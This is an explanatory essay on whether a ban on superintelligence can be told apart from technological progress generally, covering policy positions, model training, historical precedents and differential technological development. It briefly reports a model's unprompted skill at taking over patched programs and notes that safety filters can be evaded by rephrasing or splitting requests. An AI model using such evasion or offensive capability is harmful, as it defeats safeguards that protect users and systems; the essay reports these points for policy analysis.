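# Whether unrestricted AI development can be distinguished from technological progress in general

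## The dispute and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machines and software that do tasks which normally take human intelligence, such as writing text, translating speech or reading a medical scan. AI systems have improved quickly since the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and governments, companies and campaigners now disagree about whether the law should limit what developers may build. People who favour limits are often told they are against technology. Many reply that they welcome technological progress, including most of AI, and object only to particular AI systems or ways of building them. This reply assumes that unrestricted AI development can be distinguished from technological progress in general.

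Andrea Miotti is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, roughly meaning AI far more capable than any human. In September 2026 Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that such a ban is "not about AI in general", which is vital for defence, science and the economy. The ban would target swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control and that are "powerful enough to outcompete humanity". ControlAI's draft bill for the US Congress would forbid those systems and let other AI development continue. Miotti also rejected a milder proposal from the heads of the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of the most advanced capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In Miotti's view, developing superintelligence more slowly would lead to the same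 outcome.

On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he was "not going to stifle growth" of AI, which he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). "Every major new technology brings challenges," he said, and AI was no exception (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He was also responding to leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries, who had just asked for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China had joined them (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence,' rejects international oversight*).

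In the same speech, Trump announced that US government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, concluded that he did not know the word already had a technical meaning. Miotti's distinction depends on that meaning, because if the word covers all AI, a ban on superintelligence is a ban on all AI.

Trump refused what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI as a whole, but Miotti had not asked for that. He had explicitly ruled out a global regulator in favour of a coalition of countries that ban superintelligence at home and keep others from building it. The two differ on how much danger they see and on whether there is a dividing line within AI that a law could follow. The answer to the second question depends partly on how developers make these systems.

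### How developers make a frontier model

Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction. If a bank does not want its app to send money abroad, its programmers leave that function out. Developers instead train a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, through a method called deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes this method. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers feed examples into the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next output a little less wrong. After enough rounds of this on photographs, the first layers of the network respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers respond to faces or objects, even though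 nobody has written a rule for recognizing faces.

Developers build a general model in stages. They first collect and clean huge amounts of data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage, a language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of a text. The texts include chemistry papers, court judgments and computer programs, and the model predicts them better if it has picked up some chemistry, law and programming. The result is a base model with broad abilities that is not specialised for any particular task. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Finally, they build it into a product with a chat window, access to tools and filters that block some requests. Building a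 leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Developers find out what a model can do largely by testing it after training. They don't install abilities one at a time from a list at any point in this sequence, and some abilities appear that nobody predicted, even with full knowledge of the training set-up.

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos Preview from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anthropic had tested its models on roughly 7,000 entry points in software repositories and graded the failures they caused by severity, with tier 5 meaning that the attacker takes over the program's flow of execution. Two weaker models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful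 at tiers 3 and 4, and ten complete takeovers of fully patched programs. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The company attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which it said also made the model much better at repairing the flaws it could exploit.

That is one company's account of one model, and it does not prove that removing a capability is impossible. Developers can strip dangerous material from the training data, penalise certain answers in post-training, or filter requests in the finished product. These measures all take extra work to counter what the development process tends to produce, and they work imperfectly. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A developer who wants a model that writes excellent code but is very bad at breaking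 into computers cannot get one just by leaving something out.

### The vocabulary

A *capability* is something an AI system can do, whether or not its developer intended it or anyone uses it. Mythos Preview, for example, could take over programs before any criminal had tried to use it that way. A ban on superintelligence would be a less familiar kind of law than a ban on hacking, because it would restrict a capability rather than a use.

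*Narrow AI* is AI built for one task or field, such as playing chess or reading mammograms. Campaigners for limits often say they would leave it alone, but the boundary is unclear. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as a general-purpose system, though a biologist might well have called it narrow. Their reason is that people can adapt a model trained on protein structure to other jobs, such as finding where small molecules bind or designing new peptides.

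"General-purpose" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with the first. General-purpose AI is a single model or system that can do many kinds of task. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy and enables many further inventions. Trump's comparison with the Industrial Revolution treats AI as a general-purpose technology. Much of the case against limits depends on this view, since a country that holds back such a technology may also lose the inventions that would have followed. Miotti is talking about a type of system. He and Trump could both be right, because AI could change the economy as much as electricity did and there could still be one kind of AI that nobody should build.

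*Dual-use* describes knowledge or skill that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a system that writes working software can also help write malware. This is an old problem in biology and chemistry, and the Mythos result is a clear case of it in AI.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, but lawmakers have used other definitions. A bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar covers AI that either exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. An ordinance in Bloomington, Indiana, reported in Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), covers technology that can both vastly outperform any human and improve itself autonomously. The bill would therefore cover a system that could overthrow a government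 but not improve itself, while the ordinance would not.

Researchers call the self-improvement in the Bloomington text *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. When presenting the bill, Casar described the full form, in which no human takes part. Partial forms are already common practice. Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the Bloomington ordinance, said that AI does a growing share of the work of training new models and would soon do essentially all of it. He treats that point as the threshold to avoid. Since the share grows gradually, someone would have to decide how much human involvement is enough to stay below the threshold.

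### What "unrestricted" means

AI development is unrestricted when no binding rule limits what a developer may build. People often confuse this with the speed or popularity of AI development.

Whether AI development is unrestricted is a separate question from how fast it moves or how widely AI is used. A company may be free to build anything it likes and still work slowly, or it may move fast within tight rules. Anthropic's declared support for a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing frontier development concerned speed, and did not propose permanently banning any kind of system. Widely used technologies can also be restricted. Airliners are everywhere, yet a manufacturer needs a regulator's certificate before a new type can carry passengers. Bengio and colleagues report that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in their daily lives by the end of 2025, but that figure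 alone does not show how much the law restricted developers.

AI developers faced few binding restrictions. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and that risk management remained largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make parts of it a legal duty. The United States went somewhat further in 2026. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti's June article in Persuasion, described how the Trump administration had set up voluntary government reviews of models before release. When Anthropic then released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. This harsh, binding restriction governed who could use the models, but no rule stopped the company from training a stronger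 one.

Trump drew much the same line in his speech. In the longer transcript in RedState's *Trump* (2026), he promised to "encourage" the technology and "not rein it in", then almost immediately said that the Justice Department would watch it closely and that law enforcement would step in if necessary. So even he wanted the law to apply to what people do with AI once they have it.

Very few people defend unrestricted AI development by that name. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports an October 2025 US poll in which 5% of adults favoured unregulated development and almost three quarters wanted strong regulation. The poll was released with a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, so the wording of its questions warrants some caution, but a gap that wide would probably remain if the wording changed.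 "Unrestricted" describes the law in 2026 better than it describes anyone's stated ideal. The current dispute is over which limits to have and whether any of them should apply to building AI as well as using it.

### Three questions in one

The claim that people can distinguish unrestricted AI development from technological progress in general combines three claims, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one.

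The dispute involves three questions. The first, coherence, is whether a person can consistently favour technological progress and oppose some AI development, on grounds that amount to more than dislike of a particular invention. The second, separability, is whether developers can in practice build the systems people want without also producing the capabilities people fear. The third, enforceability, is whether a legislature can write a test that officials can apply to a specific system, preferably before it is built, and then get developers to obey it, including those in other countries.

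A person may think the distinction is coherent and still answer no to the other two questions. Drunk drivers differed from sober ones before anyone had invented a breath test, though police had trouble proving who was drunk. Similarly, if Miotti's distinction could not be enforced, it would not yet be much use to a court, but it could still be coherent.

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in July 2026 as a reply to Miotti, questions whether harmful AI capabilities can be separated from beneficial ones. It distinguishes good uses from bad ones and supports a clear international statement that designing deadly viruses with AI is unacceptable. But the same AI might rapidly produce a vaccine, perhaps even a universal one, and a ban on the system would prevent both. The article therefore favors testing and approving the more powerful systems over banning advanced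 AI. Someone who thinks the danger is great enough could accept the same premise and conclude that all such development has to stop. Doubt about separability thus weakens the case for a narrow ban, but it doesn't settle whether policy should be less restrictive or more.

Bloomington's city council passed its ordinance in early November 2026, aiming it at superintelligence and not at AI in general. Rollo conceded that the city could not currently enforce it because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to a ban on drugs that are "too strong" and asked how anyone would know. Cate, who does not oppose regulation, suggested that the city start with things it could control, such as its road cameras and its purchases of digital technology. Rollo replied, according to Indiana Public Media, that a fine of $2,500 a day would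 mean nothing to OpenAI anyway. The hope was that hundreds of cities would pass similar bans, until lawmakers with more power had to take up the question.

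## Whether favouring progress means favouring every technology

The usual argument against limiting AI is that most past technologies did more good than harm, and that most fears about them proved wrong. Since AI is a technology, the argument goes, governments should not restrict it. Trump drew on this argument when he said at the United Nations that every major new technology brings challenges. The fullest version comes from Marc Andreessen, who co-created an early web browser and co-founded a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

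In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) supports the first premise by listing problems that led people to invent solutions, such as starvation (the Green Revolution), darkness (electric lighting) and pandemics (vaccines). He also argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, that leaves technology. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. If that is right, a government that blocks an invention mostly hurts people who had no stake in the company that made it.

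He had argued for the second premise a few months earlier, in an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. He wrote that every new technology that mattered, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, had set off a moral panic. But in the passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, Andreessen allows that a panic may start from "a legitimate concern" and then inflate it. This is a substantial concession, because it means somebody has to examine the concern before dismissing it.

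The manifesto then argues against delaying AI, which Andreessen calls a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that it is "a form of murder" to let people die by preventing an AI that would have saved them. He criticises the Precautionary Principle just as strongly. This is roughly the rule that regulators may act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it, and in his view it would have stopped nearly all progress since people first used fire.

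Even if both historical premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion, because they are claims about most technologies, and a technology that is very likely to do good can still need rules. Vaccines are on Andreessen's list, and in rich countries nobody may sell one until a regulator has seen the trial results. Governments regulated much of the technology he cites, often after an early disaster, so its record is little evidence of how it would have turned out without rules. The list of mistaken fears is also weak evidence, because some fears came true, as with asbestos and leaded petrol, and others look exaggerated today partly because people acted on them.

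The claim about lives is stronger, and people who favour restriction often pass over it. If AI would bring a cure, delaying it means that some patients die who would have lived. But that loss has to be weighed against whatever the delay achieves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year, so a year's delay loses 5 million. If the extra year of safety work cuts the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point, it saves 8 million lives on average, and the delay is worth it. If it cuts the chance by half as much, it saves 4 million, and the delay is a mistake. If the year achieves nothing for safety, the 5 million lives are lost for no benefit. Andreessen's sentence covers only this last case, and he also assumes that any restriction slows the medical systems along with the dangerous ones.

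"Murder" is the wrong word. When a patient dies of a disease that has no cure yet, people blame the disease. By Andreessen's standard, an investor who backed a photo-sharing app with money that could have gone to a cancer laboratory would also be guilty of murder.

### One word for many things

In 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, put campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" on its list of modern Luddites. The label is accurate only if opposing one kind of weapon means opposing technology in general.

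Critics call this a bucket error, which means grouping different things together in one's mind, so that a fact about some of them seems true of all. Ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors are all technologies. People applied knowledge to make each of them, and each lets somebody do something new, which may be good or bad. People who list the successes of technology tend to leave out nerve gas, although it is applied chemistry. The treaty against chemical weapons has not visibly slowed chemistry.

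Elmore and De Simone, who run the campaign group PauseAI US, apply this to AI in *Pausing AI is progress*. They argue that accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, lump all technologies together regardless of their effects. They also accuse them of hindsight bias, of looking back only at the successes and so expecting the next technology to succeed too. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX that lost a door panel in mid-air. The aircraft was new and complex, but passengers want progress in aviation to mean, above all, safer aeroplanes. They add that a superintelligent system, unlike a steam engine or smartphone, could have goals of its own.

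The objection to judging AI by the broad category of technology is sound. It also applies to people who distrust AI because they distrust modern technology in general.

The claim in the title is weaker. Elmore and De Simone want a pause during which companies would release no new frontier models. They would want further conditions met before anyone considered building superintelligence, even if researchers found a way to make it safe. These include broad public consent, perhaps through a global referendum. A pause on those terms could last indefinitely, and it would still be a halt even if it were called progress. Andreessen, who argues for the opposite side, writes that "growth is progress", and he too defines progress in a way that assumes his conclusion.

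"Progress" can mean an increase in knowledge and tools, or it can mean things getting better, and one can easily happen without the other. Someone who cares about things getting better has good reason to welcome most new knowledge and tools, but can oppose a particular tool without contradicting themselves, much as a doctor can believe in medicine and refuse to prescribe a certain drug. The position of people like Miotti is therefore at least consistent, but its consistency is no reason to think AI is one of the exceptions.

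### How much the record should count

Defenders of the track record have a good answer to the bucket argument. They can agree that no category settles the matter and still use the record as a rule of thumb. Someone who believes that lying is wrong may accept that a few lies are justified, but will want a strong reason for each. On this view, "technology is good" is also a rule that allows exceptions when there are strong reasons for them.

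They add that people are biased against new things. Many adults readily use devices that seemed alarming ten years ago but are suspicious of this year's. They also ask what category would replace the broad one. Classing AI with "alien minds" or "weapons" makes the forecast much darker, but there are no known alien minds to learn from, and calling AI a weapon assumes what is in dispute.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how the record and the particulars combine. In its simplest form:

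odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often this kind of evidence turns up for harmful technologies than for beneficial ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 technologies would do more harm than good if nobody restricted them. The base rate of harm is then 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that for 16 of those 20, leading researchers publicly warn that their own field could cause a catastrophe. How strongly such a warning indicates harm depends on how often researchers also give it about the 980 good technologies.

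| Share of beneficial technologies that draw the warning | Likelihood ratio | Chance of net harm, given the warning | Harm must exceed benefit by this factor for a ban to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3 | 2.6% | 37 |
| 4% | 20 | 29% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 80 | 62% | 0.6 |

In the middle row, about 39 good technologies draw the warning alongside the 16 bad ones, so about 29% of the technologies that draw it are bad. The top row is the world Andreessen describes, where nearly everything important causes a panic. A warning there carries almost no information, so the record outweighs it. In the bottom row, experts seldom raise a false alarm, so the particulars outweigh the record. Harm becomes as likely as not at a likelihood ratio of 49.

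A government need not wait for that point. The last column assumes a crude ban that prevents all of the harm and gives up all of the benefit. At a 29% chance of harm, such a ban is worthwhile if the harm would be more than two and a half times as large as the benefit. With no warning, only the 2% base rate, a ban would still be worthwhile if the possible harm were more than 49 times the benefit. People can imagine a harm that large from almost any invention, so Andreessen's complaint about the Precautionary Principle is a serious one here. The size of the harm therefore needs evidence as much as its probability does.

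This calculation is harder with real warnings. Two pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 5, multiply to 25 only if they are independent, and ten scientists who sign one letter after reading the same paper are closer to one warning than to ten. The true base rate is also unknown, because nobody has a census of technologies. The formula can't determine whether AI is dangerous, but it narrows the dispute over moral panics to a question people could investigate, namely how often warnings of this kind, from people in this position, were about technologies that turned out fine.

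### Refusing one technology and keeping the rest

Andreessen's argument also assumes, without quite saying so, that a society cannot turn down one technology without losing others. If it could, banning one kind of AI would mean giving up only that kind. The mathematician John von Neumann stated this premise in a 1955 essay, which *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses at length. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". But he expected whatever safety there was to come from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and did not conclude that governments should stand aside.

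Nielsen, a scientist who used to work on AI, largely accepts this but allows for an exception. Somebody might discover a cheap, easy way to cause mass destruction that no defence could stop. Nielsen argues that the only protection would then be to suppress the branches of research that lead to it.

History offers some tests of whether societies can do that, and the results are mixed.

#### Recombinant DNA

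In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, usually a bacterium. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. Laboratories complied, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the pause.

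They chose a scale that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment:

- Minimal risk called for ordinary hygiene, such as lab coats and no eating at the bench.
- Low risk added restricted access and safety cabinets for any step that could throw droplets into the air.
- Moderate risk required rooms with lowered air pressure, so that air flowed in and not out, and host bacteria too weakened to thrive outside the laboratory.
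- High risk required airlocks, showers, changes of clothing and treatment of all air and waste.

The scientists deferred a few experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the scheme into rules for the research it funded. It began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 people with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

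Both camps can cite this case as support. The fears were largely mistaken, as Andreessen would predict, but the precautions did little harm and the field flourished under them. The rest of biology remained unrestricted throughout, as did most gene splicing once a laboratory had the right equipment. AI is harder to handle this way. Biologists could weaken their bacteria and seal the room, whereas an AI company usually wants its product to act for customers on the open internet. Public agencies also funded most of the early DNA work, so they could set conditions on it.

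#### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

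The original treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 to require a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and limits on trade with non-members made it costly to stay outside. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

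People kept their refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Manufacturers changed the gas inside, and the treaty allowed extra time for asthma inhalers. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

The phase-out of CFCs is the clearest example of rejecting one technology while still meeting the need it served. It was also an unusually easy case. A CFC has a chemical formula, instruments can detect it in the air, and a few large companies made most of the supply and could profit from selling the replacement. With AI, no instrument can detect a dangerous capability from a distance. It is also unclear what would replace a frontier model, because customers pay for the same generality that worries people, though narrow AI could do some of the jobs.

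#### Mirror life

The most recent case is mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why that worries biologists. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets by shape, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium. Most antibiotics would also fail. The bacterium could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies.

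In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published an analysis in *Science* urging that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a 299-page technical report accompanied the analysis, and several members of the group had seen making mirror organisms as a long-term goal. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major US grant for mirror-cell research. By the logic of the Bayesian example, a warning from people who give up their own project deserves more weight than one from bystanders, because it is rarer.

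The scientists would restrict only self-replicating mirror organisms, not individual mirror molecules, which chemists value as possible drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The WHO thinks chemical synthesis could supply enough of these molecules without mirror bacteria, and sees few other benefits in the bacteria beyond satisfying curiosity. It estimates that no one will be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade.

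The restraint has held so far. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Some signatories described the appeal in Think Global Health and said they knew of no scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have ruled out paying for it. In the summer of 2026 the White House ruled out federal funding in the *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), posted online by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The policy is not a law against building mirror life, and stopping privately funded work would take further legislation, according to CITI Program, a provider of research-ethics training. No government had passed such a ban by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese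 report on the American policy. An international conference in Singapore took up the subject again on 28 September.

Scientists disagree about where to stop. Participants in a 2026 workshop at the US National Academies disagreed about the threat but wanted unambiguous technical milestones at which work would halt for review. One candidate was the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that builds proteins, because it might open a path to self-replication. *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"*, by five scholars in Issues in Science and Technology, also asks for a clearer and more practicable line than the one in *Science*. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, mentions a doubt from British government advisers, who said the reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells.

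The American policy also shows that a restriction can cover research nobody meant to restrict. Mirror life is a small part of the policy, which withholds federal funding from seven kinds of research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Huxiu reports that it covers all pathogens, while earlier rules focused on those that could cause a pandemic. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky experiments, said the policy could turn out too lax as well as too strict.

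Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five conditions that made the mirror-life pause possible: the field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, no commercial money had gone into the work, the community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on getting there first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own research. AI clearly fails the conditions on money, community size and state rivalry. Mirror life was also easy to refuse, since nobody had made it and hardly anyone needed it. Two years of restraint is encouraging, but it isn't much of a test when the technology is at least a decade away.

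Even here, restraint depends on whether rivals also hold back. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advises the United States to engage China from the start, because an agreement only among allies could provoke the race it was meant to prevent. Miotti's coalition against superintelligence would run the same risk if China stayed out.

#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the standard example of restriction that went too far. Andreessen thinks that stopping its large-scale use may have been the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 American plants by 2000. The United States had about 100 in 2000. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

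Governments left coal free to fill much of the gap. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting the accident at Chernobyl. Deaths from air pollution are scattered and anonymous, which makes them less vivid than reactor accidents, and a regulator whose job is reactor safety has no reason to count them. This is an example of the harm from delay that Andreessen describes, in a case where the safer technology already existed and people could measure the difference.

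His history is too simple, however. American utilities were cancelling reactors in the 1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, because construction costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Historians usually trace the Precautionary Principle to West German environmental policy of the same decade, particularly on clean air, which does not fit his claim that people invented it to stop nuclear power. And France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity despite having anti-nuclear campaigners too.

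Several countries refused nuclear power but kept the rest of modern technology, including nuclear medicine. Critics think they rejected the wrong technology. A government could make the same mistake with AI, and it would have less evidence to guide it, because engineers had decades of reactor operation and several accidents to study, whereas nobody has operated a superintelligence.

### Technologies that nobody built

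The famous cases may make restraint seem rarer than it is, because histories cover the weapons that states built much more than those they abandoned at the design stage. Later readers also tend to assume that the abandoned weapons would never have worked.

The footnotes list many technologies that people abandoned, delayed or never built. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt at a treaty had failed. The United States also dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for generations because they wrongly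 thought Parliament had outlawed them.

The list of abandoned projects refutes the strong claim that people always build whatever they can, but it doesn't prove that governments can hold back any technology they choose. Many of the projects were abandoned because of cost, technical trouble or bureaucratic infighting, and fear of the consequences was only one motive among several. The projects also tended to need long, expensive work before they brought any return, and often a single institution controlled that work. AI brings returns at every stage of its development, and many companies in several countries are building it.

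Sceptics of restraint grant that societies have refused technologies, but say no precedent combines the three things that make AI hard to restrain: the public barely registers the danger and scientists disagree about it, stopping would be very expensive, and all the leading countries would have to agree quickly. Restricting CFCs required a global agreement, but the ozone hole could be photographed and the replacements were affordable. Preventing mirror life also requires one, but countries would lose almost nothing by giving it up.

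Part of this is out of date. The danger is no longer obscure now that more than 20 governments have asked for binding safety measures and an American president has answered them at the General Assembly, though experts still disagree about how great it is. What a restriction would sacrifice depends on the proposal. Taking away AI systems that businesses already use would damage the existing economy. Declining to build a more powerful system would give up gains that nobody has yet had. Those gains may be enormous, but people have given up uncertain gains many times, as they did with most of the technologies on that list.

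Speed is the harder part to answer. The Montreal Protocol was signed thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and rich countries took another nine to stop using CFCs. The mirror-life scientists believe they have at least a decade. The pause on recombinant DNA research took only months to arrange, but it bound a few hundred laboratories that mostly shared the same funders. People who expect superintelligence within a few years are asking for an agreement reached as quickly as the recombinant DNA pause and as broad as the Montreal Protocol.

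## Speeding up some technologies and slowing others

People who can't stop a technology may still be able to influence when it arrives. This is the idea behind *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. It is the main theory that allows someone to favour progress and still want to restrict parts of it.

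The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He wanted people to delay the "implementation" of dangerous technologies and hasten that of beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. When he restated the principle in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he replaced "implementation" with "development", which plainly covers research as well as use. He also singled out technologies that raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

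### If everything gets built in the end

The principle of speeding up some technologies and slowing others answers an argument that Bostrom partly accepts. In 2002 he thought governments probably could not prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least if making it took no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban might be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

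In *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in the online summary *Differential technological development*, Bostrom described what he called the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that unless research more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Opponents of restriction conclude that restricting research is futile. They argue that if one government cuts off funding, researchers elsewhere will do the work, and that government will give up the benefits without making anyone safer.

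Bostrom noticed that scientists almost never oppose an increase in their funding on the grounds that the work will get done anyway, although this argument would apply equally well there. His main reply to the argument is that the conjecture leaves open when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances.

A technology that is eventually built can still take a long time to arrive. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s and that engineers had built most of it by 1991. For anyone worried about the next thirty years, a delay that long is as good as a ban. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen defends leaky bans on similar grounds, comparing them to house locks, which people use even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

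An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Biologists are on course to learn how to make a dangerous virus in year 10 and a fully effective vaccine against it in year 15. Each year in between, there is a 2% chance that somebody releases the virus.

| Policy | Virus | Vaccine | Years without a vaccine | Chance of a release in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.6% |
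| Virus two years later, vaccine three years sooner | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Both five years later | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 | 9.6% |
| All research at half speed | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 18.3% |
| All research at double speed | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.9% |

People end up with both technologies in every row of the table, as the completion conjecture predicts, but the danger along the way varies greatly. The table is a problem for anyone who wants to slow everything down, because postponing both inventions by five years leaves the gap unchanged, and halving the speed of all research doubles it.

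*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a general argument for the last row. In its model, large organisations have the newest capabilities and small groups get them T years later. If capabilities grow at a rate g each year, the balance between the protection that large organisations can provide and the harm that small groups can do is

protection ÷ harm = (s ÷ o) × (1 + g)^T

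where s and o are how readily science yields safe and offensive capabilities. With a ten-year lag, growth of 2% a year multiplies the ratio by 1.22, and growth of 4% multiplies it by 1.48. Slower science lets the small groups catch up.

In the AI version of the same model, small groups immediately get some fraction of the capabilities they would otherwise have waited for. If they get half, doubling growth from 2% to 4% raises the multiplier only from 1.10 to 1.19, and if they get everything, the speed of science makes no difference. The danger in this model comes from those who lag behind, so it has little bearing on superintelligence, where the feared system would be the most advanced in the world.

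Delay can still help if useful work continues in the meantime. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how quickly society should scale up a risky technology, allows for laws and safeguards that make a harmful technology safe. It assumes that this gets harder as the technology grows, which makes time more valuable early on. But delay can increase risk if that work is unproductive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI, and in one version safety research is only a quarter as productive as the baseline estimate. A ceiling on risk then raises the overall chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because developers have to go so slowly that the lower monthly risk adds up to more over the many extra months. That figure depends on how the model defines the hazard, but the mechanism is plausible.

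### How one technology makes another safer

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's rather abstract principle into a scheme for people who fund and regulate research. It distinguishes technologies that increase a risk from safety, defensive and substitute technologies, which can each reduce it.

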